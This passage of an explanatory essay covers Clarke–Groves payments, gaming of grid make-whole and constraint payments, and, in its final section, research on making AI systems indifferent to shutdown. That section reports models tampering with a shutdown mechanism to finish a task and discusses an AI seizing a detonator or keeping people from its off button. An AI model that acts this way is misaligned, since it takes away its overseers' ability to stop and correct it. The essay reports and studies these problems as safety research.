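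Without A, the total would be −£50 and the council would leave the land alone. Her report therefore costs B and C £50 between them, so she pays £50 and keeps £10 of her £60 gain. Without B, the total would be +£30 and the council would build anyway, so B pays nothing. C pays nothing for the same reason.

B would like to stop the car park, but exaggerating doesn't help him.

| Loss B reports | Council's decision | B's charge | Where B ends up |
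|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | Builds | £0 | −£20 |
| £20 (the truth) | Builds | £0 | −£20 |
| £29 | Builds | £0 | −£20 |
| £35 | Does not build | £30 | −£30 |

If B reports £35, he changes the decision and has to pay for the net loss this causes the other two, which is A's £60 minus the £30 that C is spared. He would pay £30 to avoid a loss of £20.

A can't gain by lying either. If she reports £45, the council doesn't build and she loses her £10 gain. If the car park were worth only £40 to her and she still claimed £60, she would pay £50 for it.

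### Why the truth is the best report

Let vᵢ(x) be the true value of option x to person i, and rᵢ(x) the value that person reports. The council picks the option x* with the highest total of reported values. Person i then pays

pᵢ = hᵢ − Σ rⱼ(x*),

where the sum covers everyone except i, and hᵢ is any amount that i's own report cannot change. In the version above, usually called the Clarke rule, hᵢ is the highest total the others could have had if the council had ignored i. For A that is zero, because B and C would do best with no car park. Their reports for the car park add up to −£50, so A pays 0 − (−£50) = £50.

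Person i is left with

vᵢ(x*) − pᵢ = vᵢ(x*) + Σ rⱼ(x*) − hᵢ.

She can't change hᵢ, so she wants the council to choose the option with the highest sum of her true value and the others' reported values. The council chooses the option with the highest sum of her reported value and theirs. If she tells the truth, these sums are the same, so the council chooses the option she wants. A lie might change the council's choice, but it can't make her better off. Telling the truth is therefore best for her, whether or not the others are honest.

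In Groves's version, each manager receives his own division's profit plus the profit that head office expects the other divisions to make, minus a fixed charge that Groves compares to the price of a franchise. Head office doesn't need to know how accurate the managers' reports are, because a manager who misleads it into a bad decision loses as much as the whole company does.

### What the payment equalises

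In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2007) state the general result that each person's payoff equals total welfare (their own true value plus the values everyone else reports) plus a term that their own report can't affect.

| Person | Value of the car park | Payment with hᵢ = 0 | Result | hᵢ under the Clarke rule | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +£60 | Pays £50 | +£10 | £0 | +£10 |
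| B | −£20 | Receives £30 | +£10 | £30 | −£20 |
| C | −£30 | Receives £40 | +£10 | £40 | −£30 |

With hᵢ at zero, all three end up with £10, the total welfare from the car park, so they would all want the council to build it. The Clarke rule subtracts a different amount from each of them, but anything B does still changes his payoff by exactly as much as it changes total welfare. When he blocked the car park by reporting £35, total welfare fell from £10 to zero and his payoff fell from −£20 to −£30.

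Clarke–Groves payments therefore make people indifferent only when the group as a whole is indifferent. If the car park were worth exactly £50 to A, she would pay £50 for it and wouldn't care what the council decided. The dealer with the rare book was in the same position when the collector offered £120.

B loses £20 and gets no compensation, whereas the buyer of that book could claim damages. Kesselheim (2020), in *VCG Mechanisms*, proves that truthful participants never end up with a net loss under the Clarke rule, but the proof assumes that every option is worth at least zero to everyone. That assumption is reasonable for bidders who can leave without buying anything, but not for a neighbour who has to live beside a car park.

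### Why B and C don't get the money

A has paid £50, which equals B and C's combined loss, but if the council promised to pay them whatever losses they reported, B could gain by exaggerating his. If he reports £29 instead of his true loss of £20, the total is still positive, at +£1, so the council builds. A pays £59, and B receives £29, which leaves him £9 ahead.

C has the same incentive to exaggerate. If B reported his loss honestly, C could claim a loss of up to £39 and the council would still approve the car park. But if B claims £29 and C claims £39, the total is −£8 and the council rejects a worthwhile car park. Tideman and Tullock accept that someone who suffers a large loss may seem to deserve compensation, but point out that offering it would encourage people to overstate their losses.

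Splitting A's payment equally among the three neighbours would give B a reason to exaggerate. By reporting £29 instead of £20, he would raise her payment by £9 and his own share by £3. To keep everyone honest, the council has to give the money to outsiders or waste it.

The council could hire a surveyor to estimate B's loss and pay B that amount. B couldn't inflate the figure, but he would be paid too little if his loss was larger than the estimate and too much if it was smaller. To compensate him exactly in every case, the payment would have to rise with his actual loss, and only B knows how large that is. The courts had the same difficulty with Forsyth's swimming pool.

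Not paying victims does have the advantage of giving them a reason to limit their losses. If the singer who cancelled had owed her damages to somebody else, the club owner would have bought fewer posters, because he would have had to bear his own loss.

The method can be brutal to losers. Tideman and Tullock consider a proposal to demolish one person's house and turn the site into a park. If the neighbours report a gain larger than the occupant's loss, the occupant loses the house. Tideman and Tullock expect people would want constitutional limits on such proposals, for example a rule against taking property without reasonable compensation. Somebody other than the owner would then have to set the amount.

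### A budget that doesn't balance

In a large group, there may be very little money to waste, because one person's report rarely changes the decision. Tideman and Tullock think that with more than about 100 voters, the council could share the money equally and barely affect anyone's incentives. Clarke suggests estimating the surplus in advance and refunding that amount regardless of what people report. He calculates that with more than ten people whose assigned shares of the cost typically differ by 10% from what the last unit is worth to them, the surplus would be at most 0.05% of the total cost.

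When people trade with each other, Clarke–Groves payments usually leave a deficit. Suppose Erika's piano is worth £300 to her and £500 to Peter. Peter pays £300, the value Erika gives up, and Erika receives £500, the value Peter gains. An outsider has to supply the £200 difference, which equals the entire gain from the sale.

Vickrey found the same shortfall in his plan for a state trading agency and called it the "basic drawback". He also noticed that suppliers could get better terms by merging. Since taxes are costly to collect and distort other decisions, he doubted that anyone could ever justify carrying out the plan in full.

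A different formula won't remove the shortfall. In the 1970s Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if people's values can take any form, Clarke–Groves payments are the only ones that always lead to the best decision and make truth-telling best whatever others say. They also showed that no choice of hᵢ balances the budget in every case. Ausubel and Milgrom prove a related result for auctions in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. If losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything, only one choice of hᵢ is possible.

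An organiser can balance the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee that people will report honestly. Novikov's survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes one way to do this, the expected externality mechanism. A pays for the average effect her report would have on the others, based on the probabilities of the values they might hold. B's report doesn't change what A pays, so he can receive some of the money without gaining a reason to exaggerate. But telling the truth is best only on average, and only if the others are honest and the organiser has the probabilities right. Some people may also refuse to join because they expect to lose by taking part.

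In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this last problem is unavoidable when a buyer and a seller have private valuations and it isn't certain in advance that they should trade. No set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale while also giving both sides reason to report their valuations honestly, letting either walk away and requiring no outside money.

With the evenly spread valuations of the first piano example, splitting the difference captures at best about 84% of the possible gains and needs no subsidy. Clarke–Groves payments capture all of the gains but need a subsidy equal to those gains. If raising each £1 of tax wastes more than about 16p, splitting the difference does better overall. Claims that Clarke–Groves payments are perfectly efficient leave out the cost of raising the subsidy. Rothkopf (2007) makes the same general objection in *Thirteen Reasons Why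 the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*.

### When A knows more about C's loss than C does

The proof that truth-telling is best assumes that people know their own values. Suppose the car park might flood C's cellar, which would raise her loss from £30 to £70. Only A has seen the drainage survey, and it predicts a flood. The true total is −£30, so the council shouldn't build. But if A keeps quiet, C will report £30 in good faith, and A will pay £50 for a car park worth £60 to her.

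A can now influence the figures that determine her own charge, which the formula was supposed to prevent. Groves avoided the problem by assuming that each division's profit depended only on its own circumstances, and that these revealed nothing about any other division. In 2001 Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed that without some such assumption, often no payment rule leads to the best decision.

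One remedy, proposed by Claudio Mezzetti in 2004, is to set the payments after everyone has experienced the result. A would then owe £90, so she would do better to disclose the survey. However, C would have to report the damage to her cellar, and she wouldn't receive any of A's money, so she would have no reason either to lie or to take care over her report.

### Charges for values that change

The car park is a single decision, but some groups have to decide repeatedly, as when several firms share a machine, and their values may change from week to week. In 2010 Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki extended the Clarke rule to such cases with the dynamic pivot mechanism. Each week everyone reports what they have learned, and the organiser chooses the plan with the highest expected total value, present and future. Each person then pays an amount equal to the loss their participation that week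 causes the others, including any effect on later weeks.

For example, suppose A could use a machine this week for a job worth £100, while B could use it for one worth £80. Wear from A's job would also reduce what B can earn with the machine next week by £30. To use it, A must pay £80 for the week B loses and £30 for the wear. The total of £110 is more than her job is worth, so she lets B use the machine. If she had to pay only the £80, she would use it herself, and the pair would be £10 worse off.

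The following week, the organiser recalculates the charges from new reports. Like a tracking payment, the charge changes with events, but it depends on other people's losses, which the payer has less power to inflate. From any date onwards, a person's expected gain from staying equals the amount their participation is expected to add to the group's total.

This is hard for the organiser, who needs a good model of how everyone's values are likely to change and must redo the plan for the future without each participant in turn. The incentive to be honest is also weaker, because B may lie next week in response to something A reports today. Telling the truth is therefore best for A only if she can expect the others to be truthful too. Each person's news must still concern their own values, so a survey that predicts a flood in someone else's cellar would cause the same trouble as before.

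### Two supporters who lie together

The proof covers one person acting alone, but a group can do much better by lying together. Suppose a project is worth £10 to each of two residents and would cost five others £10 each. The total is −£30, so the council should reject it. If both supporters claim the project is worth £100 to them, the total becomes +£150. It would still be +£50 if either supporter's report were removed, so neither report changes the decision by itself and neither supporter pays anything. The project goes ahead, and the supporters gain £20 in total while the other five residents lose £50.

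Tideman and Tullock concede that coalitions can exploit their process, but say the same of every other voting system they know of. In this case, though, a simple majority vote would have defeated the project by five to two. Clarke thought that people would have too little to gain from side deals, except in small groups. His calculation covers only the surplus they could recover, and leaves out what supporters could gain by getting a project built at other people's expense.

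The two supporters have to trust each other. If one of them backs out and reports £10, the council still builds. But the other supporter's report becomes decisive, and she has to pay £40 for something worth £10. He pays nothing either way, so he has no financial reason to keep his word.

One person using two names doesn't have this worry. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two radio spectrum licences. A large company would pay $2 billion for the pair but has no use for just one. A small company values each licence at $0.5 billion, so it should lose. But if it enters under two names and each name bids $2 billion for a single licence, it wins both and pays nothing. Neither name owes anything because removing it would not help the large company, whose bid for the pair would still be no higher than the other name's bid for one licence.

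Even with honest bidders, the seller can end up with nothing. If two separate companies each really value a single licence at $2 billion, they both win and pay zero. If only one of them had bid, it would have paid $2 billion. Few governments would want to justify to voters an auction in which an extra bidder reduced revenue from $2 billion to zero.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that these problems disappear if every bidder regards the items as substitutes, so that winning one never makes another more valuable. The problems arise here because the large company needs both licences. Many real assets are also worth more together, including neighbouring plots of land and radio licences for adjoining regions.

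### When losers set the price

In the simplest of Vickrey's auctions, the highest bidder wins a single item and pays the second-highest bid, so the price is set by a losing bidder who has no direct interest in it. B is in the same position with the car park. He can report any loss from zero to £29 without affecting himself, but every pound he adds costs A a pound. If he resents her, he can make her pay £9 more at no cost to himself, although he risks having to pay £30 if he reports too much.

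Bidders who expect to lose may also not take part. In one of Rothkopf's examples, one bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the other's is between 5 and 10. When the first bidder's value is below 5, he is certain to lose, so he gains nothing by bidding. If he stays out in those cases, the seller's average revenue falls from 4.58 to 3.33.

A dishonest auctioneer can invent a losing bid. If the real bids are $15 and $10, a fake bid of $14 makes the winner pay $14 instead of $10. Rothkopf cites a documented case. Bidders who suspect this have a reason to bid less than their true value, and then the bidder who values the item most may not win. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays their own bid, a fake losing bid doesn't affect the price.

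Honest bids can also hurt the bidder by revealing too much. Rothkopf imagines a builder who wins a government contract by bidding his true cost of $100 million. The next-lowest bid is $150 million, so he receives that amount. If the bids are public, the banks, unions and subcontractors he still has to deal with know that he can spare $50 million, so he would have done better to hide his true cost.

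The gap can also embarrass the seller. When New Zealand used Vickrey auctions to sell spectrum licences, the public could see that one firm had bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and that another had bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The government lost less than these figures suggest, because firms that had to pay their own bids would have bid less.

### Too many combinations

To calculate the payments, the organiser has to find the best outcome, then repeat the search for each winner with that winner left out. With 20 licences for sale, a bidder may have to value 1,048,575 combinations. Rothkopf points out that the work for both the organiser and the bidders can grow exponentially with the number of items, and no known method can solve every such problem quickly.

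Nisan and Ronen prove that for auctions of this kind, combining the same payment formula with essentially any reasonable approximation gives somebody a reason to lie. In their simplest example, which is deliberately artificial, Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million, and a faulty program gives it to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. If everyone is honest, Bob gets it for $1 million. Alice can do better by bidding slightly less than Bob, but then Bob wants to bid less than Alice, and nobody has a safe strategy.

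This happens because each bidder's payoff still rises and falls with total welfare. If the program misses the best outcome, a bidder may gain by reporting false values that lead it there. Nisan and Ronen let participants report their true values and also suggest other figures for the program to try, and the program keeps whichever result has the highest total value. Anyone who has thought of a useful lie can submit it as a suggestion instead. This gives participants a good reason to be honest, but honesty is no longer guaranteed to be their best strategy, as it was when the program always found the best outcome.

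### Selling advertisements

In 2007 Rothkopf knew of no one who had used the general method in real commerce. But Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, report that Facebook was using it to sell ads, and that Google, where they both worked, had adopted something close to it to sell some of its ads.

Suppose a web page has two advertising slots. The top slot gets 100 clicks and the lower one gets 60. Three advertisers value a click at £4, £3 and £1. If the £4 advertiser takes the top slot, it deprives the £3 advertiser of 40 clicks, worth £120, and the £1 advertiser of 60 clicks, worth £60. Its Clarke–Groves payment is the total, £180. Google's search auction used a simpler rule, in which each advertiser paid the next-highest bid for every click.

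| Rule, if the others bid their true values | Top slot costs | £4 advertiser's gain | Lower slot costs | £4 advertiser's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke–Groves | £180 | £220 | £60 | £180 |
| Next-highest bid per click | £300 | £100 | £60 | £180 |

The £4 advertiser does best under the Clarke–Groves rule by bidding £4 and taking the top slot, but under the simpler rule it would rather bid below £3 and take the lower one.

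Google launched the simpler auction in February 2002. A few months later Eric Veach, the engineer mainly responsible for it, devised a truthful alternative, which Varian recognised as VCG. Google considered switching that summer but decided against it. The existing auction was growing so fast that it took up the engineers' time, the new one was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to bid more than they were used to.

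Ten years later, Google had more to gain from Clarke–Groves payments. It was placing ads on other companies' web pages in many layouts, and sometimes it could get more clicks by showing one large ad instead of four small ones. The old auction had no easy way to price that choice. With Clarke–Groves payments, Google could base the price on what the other advertisers lost. Advertisers also no longer had to adjust their bids to each layout, since a click was worth much the same to them in any layout. The new system started in late 2012. It took more work than its designers had hoped, but Varian and Harris thought it was working well.

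Advertising auctions avoid many of the difficulties of spectrum auctions. An advertiser usually wants one slot on a page rather than a combination, so it can describe its value with a single number. The auctions are small and frequent, so bidders can learn how they work. Advertisers still have to trust the company running the auction to calculate the price honestly, because they can't see each other's bids.

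Google later replaced some of these auctions with first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. It switched its Ad Manager exchange in 2019, and in 2021 it announced the same change for AdSense, the service that places ads on other companies' pages. Advertisers in first-price auctions must again work out how far below their true value to bid.

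## What happened when power plants were paid to follow orders?

Electricity grid operators use indifference payments every day. They have to match supply to demand at every moment, over power lines with limited capacity. Sometimes they order a power plant to run when the market price won't cover its costs, or to stop when the owner has already sold the power. An owner who lost money by obeying would have a reason to avoid such orders, for example by reporting a fault. Operators therefore pay the owner an amount meant to make obeying as profitable as following the market.

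### Covering a plant's losses

American grid operators call the payment for running at a loss a make-whole payment, a term that bond contracts use for early repayment. In simple form, it is

payment = bid cost − market revenue,

and the operator pays nothing if the revenue is larger. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, gives the example of a plant that offers power at $50 a megawatt-hour (roughly a month's electricity for an American home). If the operator accepts the offer and the market price turns out to be $30, it pays the plant another $20.

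The bid cost is the owner's asking price, which may differ from what it spent. If the power costs $50 to produce, the owner breaks even whether or not the operator calls on the plant. If it costs $25, the owner gains $25 on every megawatt-hour and, like the overpaid caterer, wants to be called on. Competition limits this gain, because an operator usually won't choose a plant whose bid is too high. California also capped the price of a plant's minimum output, the lowest level at which it can run reliably, at twice its estimated cost.

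### JP Morgan's cheap-looking plants

In 2008 the bank JP Morgan bought its failing rival Bear Stearns and acquired the right to sell the output of several old gas plants in Southern California. Running these plants usually cost more than the market price of electricity, which averaged $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour. In January 2010 the bank's energy subsidiary rented two other units, at Huntington Beach, to gain experience before it took control of the plants. California's grid operator rarely called on the rented units, and they lost money for eight months.

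In September JP Morgan changed its bids. One unit's minimum output was 91 megawatts, which cost about $4,100 an hour to produce. JP Morgan asked for $8,199 an hour, the most it could. For the other 134 megawatts or so, it bid minus $30 a megawatt-hour, offering to pay California to take the power. Averaged over the unit's full output, the offer was only about $19 a megawatt-hour, so the operator's software often accepted it a day ahead.

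On the day itself, JP Morgan bid to buy back the extra power at slightly more than the expected market price. The operator often responded by turning the unit down to its minimum output. California had chosen the unit for its cheap power but received only the expensive minimum output.

California's payment formula also contained an error. One factor in it measured how much of the extra power a plant had delivered, and this factor fell to zero when the plant ran at its minimum. That largely cancelled the effect of the negative bids and let JP Morgan keep the market revenue from the minimum output on top of the full price it had asked for. The table shows one hour at minimum output, with a market price of $32.

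| Bid and formula | Market revenue | Make-whole payment | Profit over running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost, correct formula | $2,912 | $1,188 | $0 |
| Twice the cost, correct formula | $2,912 | $5,287 | $4,099 |
| Twice the cost, flawed formula | $2,912 | $8,199 | $7,011 |

On 22 September 2010, the other Huntington Beach unit earned $71,962 from the market and cost $106,567 to run. California added $159,987, which turned a loss of $34,605 into a profit of $125,382. Over about six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and collected $34.6 million in make-whole payments. In October, staff sent executives a "blue sky" estimate that similar bids for all the company's California plants could bring in $1.5 billion to $2 billion in profit by 2018.

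### Twelve strategies

FERC's investigators examined 12 of JP Morgan's bidding strategies in California and the Midwest, including ten that the company started during the investigation. Several took advantage of the fact that a power plant can't start or stop instantly. In one, JP Morgan bid minus $30 for the last hours of the day and won a large order. It then asked for $999 for the hours between midnight and 2 a.m. the next day. The operator had to keep buying power while the plant slowed down, and paid $999 for it when the market price was about $12.

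In Michigan, JP Morgan learned that the Midwest's grid operator had scheduled its plant for the last four hours of a Sunday. The bank then changed the plant's stated minimum running time from four hours to 20 and raised its price for most of Monday from $80 to $1,000. The grid operator's software would have kept the plant running and paid about $2.5 million for a run that used $123,000 of gas, but a human operator noticed and overrode it.

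The two grid operators asked FERC for five urgent rule changes in 2011 and 2012 because of JP Morgan's bids. FERC approved them all, and each blocked a particular tactic. California stopped the original strategy in late March 2011, and the $999 bids began in April.

In July 2013 the company agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged unjust profits. It admitted the facts about its bids but neither admitted nor denied that they broke the rules against market manipulation.

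The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* points out that the bids appeared to follow California's market rules and that the payment formulas were entirely objective. FERC answered that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software. The agency's manipulation rule does not list forbidden tactics, because no list could be complete.

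FERC understandably wanted a general ban after five rule changes in two years. But such a ban makes the legality of a bid depend partly on its purpose. A plant owner might honestly bid below cost for a few hours to avoid the expense of shutting down and restarting. Investigators have to look at emails and spreadsheets to distinguish that from manipulation, and the penalty may come years after the payments.

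### How much was the formula's fault?

California had been using the flawed formula since April 2009, more than a year before JP Morgan began its strategy. In June 2013 FERC allowed the state's grid operator, CAISO, to recalculate two years of payments. Troutman Energy Report put the expected recovery at $52 million and noted that some bidding practices had made the error worse. JP Morgan objected that the old formula was consistent with California's rules, but FERC rejected this.

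The final figure for overpayments was $47.6 million out of $213.1 million, according to CAISO's *Compliance Filing* (2014). Its monthly totals show that overpayments averaged about $1 million a month until August 2010. From September, the month JP Morgan changed its bids, they averaged $4.3 million a month until CAISO fixed the formula. The filing doesn't name the companies, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from JP Morgan. But one parent company received $24.7 million of the overpayments, more than half the total.

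More than two dozen other companies had also received too much, often by only a few thousand dollars, and a few had received too little. Most of them may have simply submitted ordinary bids and accepted the money. An error in a formula can therefore cost fairly little until someone tries to exploit it, so its early cost is not a reliable measure of what it could cost later.

The recalculation left the other $165.5 million, about 78% of the payments, in place. This is some evidence that most make-whole payments were legitimate. However, CAISO was correcting its own arithmetic, not checking whether plants had asked for more than their costs. A plant that always bid twice its cost could have kept the resulting profit.

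### Paying wind farms to stop

Britain has built many wind farms in Scotland, far from the cities that use most of the power. When the lines south are full, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) pays some wind farms to stop and pays gas plants nearer the cities to replace them. Young (2026), in *Cost of switching off wind farms passes £1.5bn, topping 2025 total*, reports that these payments had reached just over £1.51 billion by early October 2026, according to a tracker run by the energy supplier Octopus. Gas plants received £1.28 billion of that, leaving about £230 million for switching off the wind farms.

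A British plant that stops on NESO's orders can still sell its power as if it were generating. It therefore needs compensation only for income that depends on producing the power, minus any costs it saves. A wind farm that loses a subsidy of £50 a megawatt-hour needs £50 for each megawatt-hour it doesn't produce. A gas plant that saves £60 of fuel by stopping would be indifferent between running and paying NESO £60 to stop.

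Some wind farms should also pay NESO when it tells them to stop. The government's Contracts for Difference scheme guarantees a wind farm a price, and the wind farm must hand back the difference when the market price is higher. Suppose the guaranteed price is £100 and the market price is £130. The wind farm owes £30 for each megawatt-hour it generates, but nothing if NESO tells it to stop. It would be indifferent between generating and stopping if it paid NESO £30 per megawatt-hour to stop, so even if it charges nothing, it gains £30 by stopping.

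Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, found a mistake of this kind at Beatrice, an 84-turbine wind farm off the Scottish coast. It concluded that Beatrice's prices did not properly reflect the payments the wind farm avoided when it stopped generating. In 2024 the company accepted that it had broken a licence condition against excessive prices and agreed to pay £33.14 million, though it considered the breach unintentional. Ofgem also found that the company had given no meaningful thought to whether its prices complied.

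Beatrice was the fifth generator since the start of 2023 to face action under this condition, and together the five paid £78.2 million. The five included a gas plant on the Humber estuary. Ofgem's *Notice of penalty* records a £23.63 million penalty against its owner for charging too much to reduce the plant's output between 2019 and 2021.

In April 2025 Ofgem announced that it was investigating Moray East, another Scottish offshore wind farm. It said the farm's prices "appear expensive" compared with the expected cost of reducing output (offshoreWIND.biz, 2025). Ofgem's annual report (2026) lists no completed case about such prices in the year to March 2026, but the regulator doesn't publish every investigation.

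### Who says how hard the wind would have blown?

Even with the right price, NESO needs to know how much power the wind farm would have produced to work out the payment. It uses the farm's own forecast as the baseline. Suppose a farm could have produced 80 megawatt-hours but forecasts 100, and NESO tells it to stop. At £50 a megawatt-hour, the farm receives £5,000 instead of £4,000.

The news agency Bloomberg tested these forecasts by looking at periods when wind farms were not under orders to cut output. It examined 30 million records from 2018 to June 2023. According to Utility Week, 40 of the 121 farms it studied overstated their output by at least 10% on average, and 27 of those by at least 20%. City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions* puts the extra cost at close to £51 million since 2018.

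Two-thirds of the farms did not overstate their output by that much. For the rest, the comparison can't show whether they did so deliberately or because their weather model was badly adjusted. It could also miss a farm that exaggerated only when it expected an order to stop.

Energy Voice reports that Dorenell, a Scottish wind farm owned by the French company EDF, overstated its forecasts by about 26%, though by less in recent months. Dorenell was also one of the five generators that Ofgem had acted against, but that case was about its prices. Ofgem found that some of its pricing assumptions had probably let it recover more than its costs. A wind farm can therefore be overpaid because of an inflated price, an inflated forecast or both.

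Bad forecasts also cause problems beyond the payments. NESO's 2024 table *Types of Information Inaccuracies* reports that controllers had lost trust in the farms' figures and were using other forecasts to judge how much spare power was available.

### A paper mill's usual electricity bill

Some grid operators also pay customers to use less electricity when supplies are short, which is called demand response. They can't measure electricity that a customer didn't use, so they usually compare the customer's consumption with a baseline drawn from recent days. The customer can raise the payment by using more power on the days that set the baseline.

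FERC's investigators concluded that Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, had inflated the measure of its usual electricity purchases in 2007. The mill had its own generator and normally bought only part of its electricity from the grid. While New England's grid operator was measuring the mill's usual purchases, the mill turned its generator down and bought more power. It then turned the generator back up and claimed the fall in its purchases as a reduction.

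Suppose such a mill normally buys 10 megawatts, but buys 50 while the operator is setting its baseline. When the mill goes back to 10, the operator pays it for a 40-megawatt reduction, although the mill is operating as it did before it joined the scheme.

New England's rules excluded from the baseline any day on which the operator had accepted a customer's offer to reduce its use. This protected honest customers, whose baselines would otherwise have fallen each time they cut their use. But the mill could keep its inflated baseline by offering a reduction every day at a price low enough for the operator to accept. In 2013 Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million.

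In 2024 the industrial gas company Linde and an Indiana utility agreed to pay about $66.7 million in total to settle allegations about demand-response payments in the Midwest. Those allegations also involved an inflated baseline.

A wind farm's baseline is easier to check than a paper mill's. Weather stations and neighbouring farms roughly indicate how much power the turbines could have produced. A mill's electricity use depends on its orders, repairs and production plans, and its managers know much more about these than the grid operator does.

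### What the repairs gave up

Price caps are simple, but they are too generous to some plants and too strict for others. California's cap of twice the estimated cost gave JP Morgan a target to bid at. In January 2014, a cold spell pushed up gas prices in the area served by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. PJM's cap was $1,000 a megawatt-hour, so it had to ask FERC for permission to compensate plants whose costs were higher.

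PJM based its payments to those plants on documented costs. Utility Dive reports that FERC removed the usual 10% allowance for uncertainty because the owners could show how much gas they had bought and what they had paid for it. Paying documented costs comes closer to making an owner indifferent than paying a bid does. But an owner who expects full repayment has little reason to look for cheaper gas, and some costs, such as extra wear on a turbine, have no receipt. Audits also take time, so they suit rare emergencies better than daily payments.

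NESO checks wind farms' forecasts against meter readings to discourage misreporting. Since March 2025 it has expected a farm's net forecast error over a month, with over- and under-forecasts cancelling out, to be within 3% of the farm's capacity. NESO's *Guidance Note* (2026) reports that the average net error fell from 6.95% in 2023 to 3.36% in 2025. Some of this improvement came before the monitoring began, but the fall suggests that much of the earlier error was avoidable.

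From January 2027, NESO will extend the checks to other kinds of plant, with a 1% error limit for those that can control their output. Half of these plants already had errors below 0.93% in 2025, while the worst tenth had errors above 29%. Most of them therefore seem to forecast accurately, and a small group accounts for much of the problem.

The limits have to allow for honest mistakes, so they also let farms overstate their output slightly on purpose. A 500-megawatt wind farm could overstate its output by 15 megawatts and stay within 3%. If NESO told it to stop for 1,000 hours a year at £50 a megawatt-hour, the exaggeration would earn it £750,000 a year. NESO tells farms not to overstate consistently, but a small bias is hard to distinguish from random error.

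NESO also leaves out periods when it has ordered a plant to change its output, because the meter no longer shows what the plant would have produced. A farm could therefore forecast accurately most of the time and exaggerate only when it expected an order to stop. To catch this, NESO would need to compare those forecasts with weather data or the output of nearby farms.

Operators can also take money back after finding a mistake. California did this without having to prove that anyone had acted dishonestly. But CAISO sent its last corrected invoice in March 2014, almost five years after the first overpayments. Owners who know an operator may reopen old payments can't be sure what they will finally receive for following an order, so they may ask for more in advance.

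Regulators can ban a tactic once they understand it. Some plants announced they were about to shut down when NESO needed them. If such a plant would take hours to restart, NESO might have to pay a very high price to keep it running. Ofgem (2023) introduced a licence condition that bans owners from making excessive profits this way. Consumers had already paid for the tactic by then, and Ofgem still has to decide which profits are excessive.

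Britain could remove much of the need for constraint payments by setting different electricity prices in different regions. Generators in Scotland would then be unable to sell power that the grid couldn't carry south, so NESO would have no lost sales to compensate. Octopus campaigned for this change, but the government rejected it in 2025. Regional pricing would have spared NESO from estimating what each wind farm would have produced, but the farms would have borne the cost of congested power lines themselves.

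## How would an AI system be compensated for being shut down?

A grid operator compensates a wind farm so that the owner has no reason to dodge an order to stop. Researchers give AI systems similar orders in tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing how AI models respond to shutdown requests during a task, cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Compensating such a system means changing how it scores being shut down.

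### The detonator

Designers could stop the AI in Armstrong's example from seizing the guard's detonator by making the AI value its own destruction as much as a successful defection. But Armstrong points out that anyone who knew how much the AI valued defection would set that value to zero instead. He wanted a method for goals too complicated for people to understand.

He therefore made the explosion depend on a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always sets off the explosives but very occasionally doesn't. If they fail to go off, each outcome keeps its original value, u. If they do go off, its value becomes

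v = u − U₁ + U₀,

where U₁ is the average value of the outcomes with an explosion and U₀ is the average without one. Both averages cover only outcomes that share the same history up to the random event.

Suppose the AI expects 100 points if the explosives fail (U₀). If they work, there is a 50% chance that a backup copy survives. The AI gets 20 points if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so it expects 10 points on average (U₁). The formula adds the difference, 90 points, to both outcomes in which the explosives work. Those outcomes are now worth 110 and 90 points, or 100 on average, so the AI gains nothing by disabling the explosives.

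Armstrong wanted an event that the AI could neither influence nor predict, for two technical reasons. First, the event's odds would stay constant. Second, if the AI worked out beforehand that the explosives were certain to go off, it would have to average the values of impossible outcomes, which means dividing zero by zero.

A commenter on Armstrong's blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* raised a problem that shows another advantage. Somebody who is indifferent to dying buys a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of gaining him 99 points and a 99% chance of losing him 1, so its average value is zero. He also arranges to be killed if the ticket loses. Everyone who survives in his position has now won, so if he values death as much as the average survival, death is worth 99 points to him too, and the plan seems to guarantee him 99 points.

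Armstrong replied that his formula compares only outcomes with the same history up to the random event. By the time the detonator fires, the ticket has already lost, whether or not the explosives work. Death is therefore worth −1, and the AI gains nothing from the plan. The plan could work only if the AI could influence the random event. The commenter agreed.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applies the method to an off button. The button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event either lets it through or, very rarely, blocks it. Designers then set the value of shutdown equal to the value of the case in which the signal is blocked. Armstrong preferred this to making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. That belief is hard to define precisely, and giving false beliefs to a very capable system could have unpredictable effects.

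The baseline is what happens if someone presses the button but the signal fails. This may differ from what would happen if nobody pressed it. If the operators would respond to a failed signal by cutting the power, the AI might expect only 20 points after a failed signal, instead of the 100 it would usually expect. Compensation would then make shutdown worth 20 points, and the AI would have a strong reason to keep people away from the button.

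The compensation also covers only one method of shutdown. Another commenter expected an AI with Armstrong's adjustment to keep behaving well until it could survive every other countermeasure, so ignoring the explosives would make little difference. Armstrong accepted that the difference might be small, but suggested that the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time.

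### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues use a simpler model, in which the system acts once before and once after it learns whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button. Its programmers have written two utility functions. U_N scores how well the system does its normal work, and U_S scores how well it shuts down. They need to combine the two so that:

1. The system shuts down if someone presses the button.
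2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
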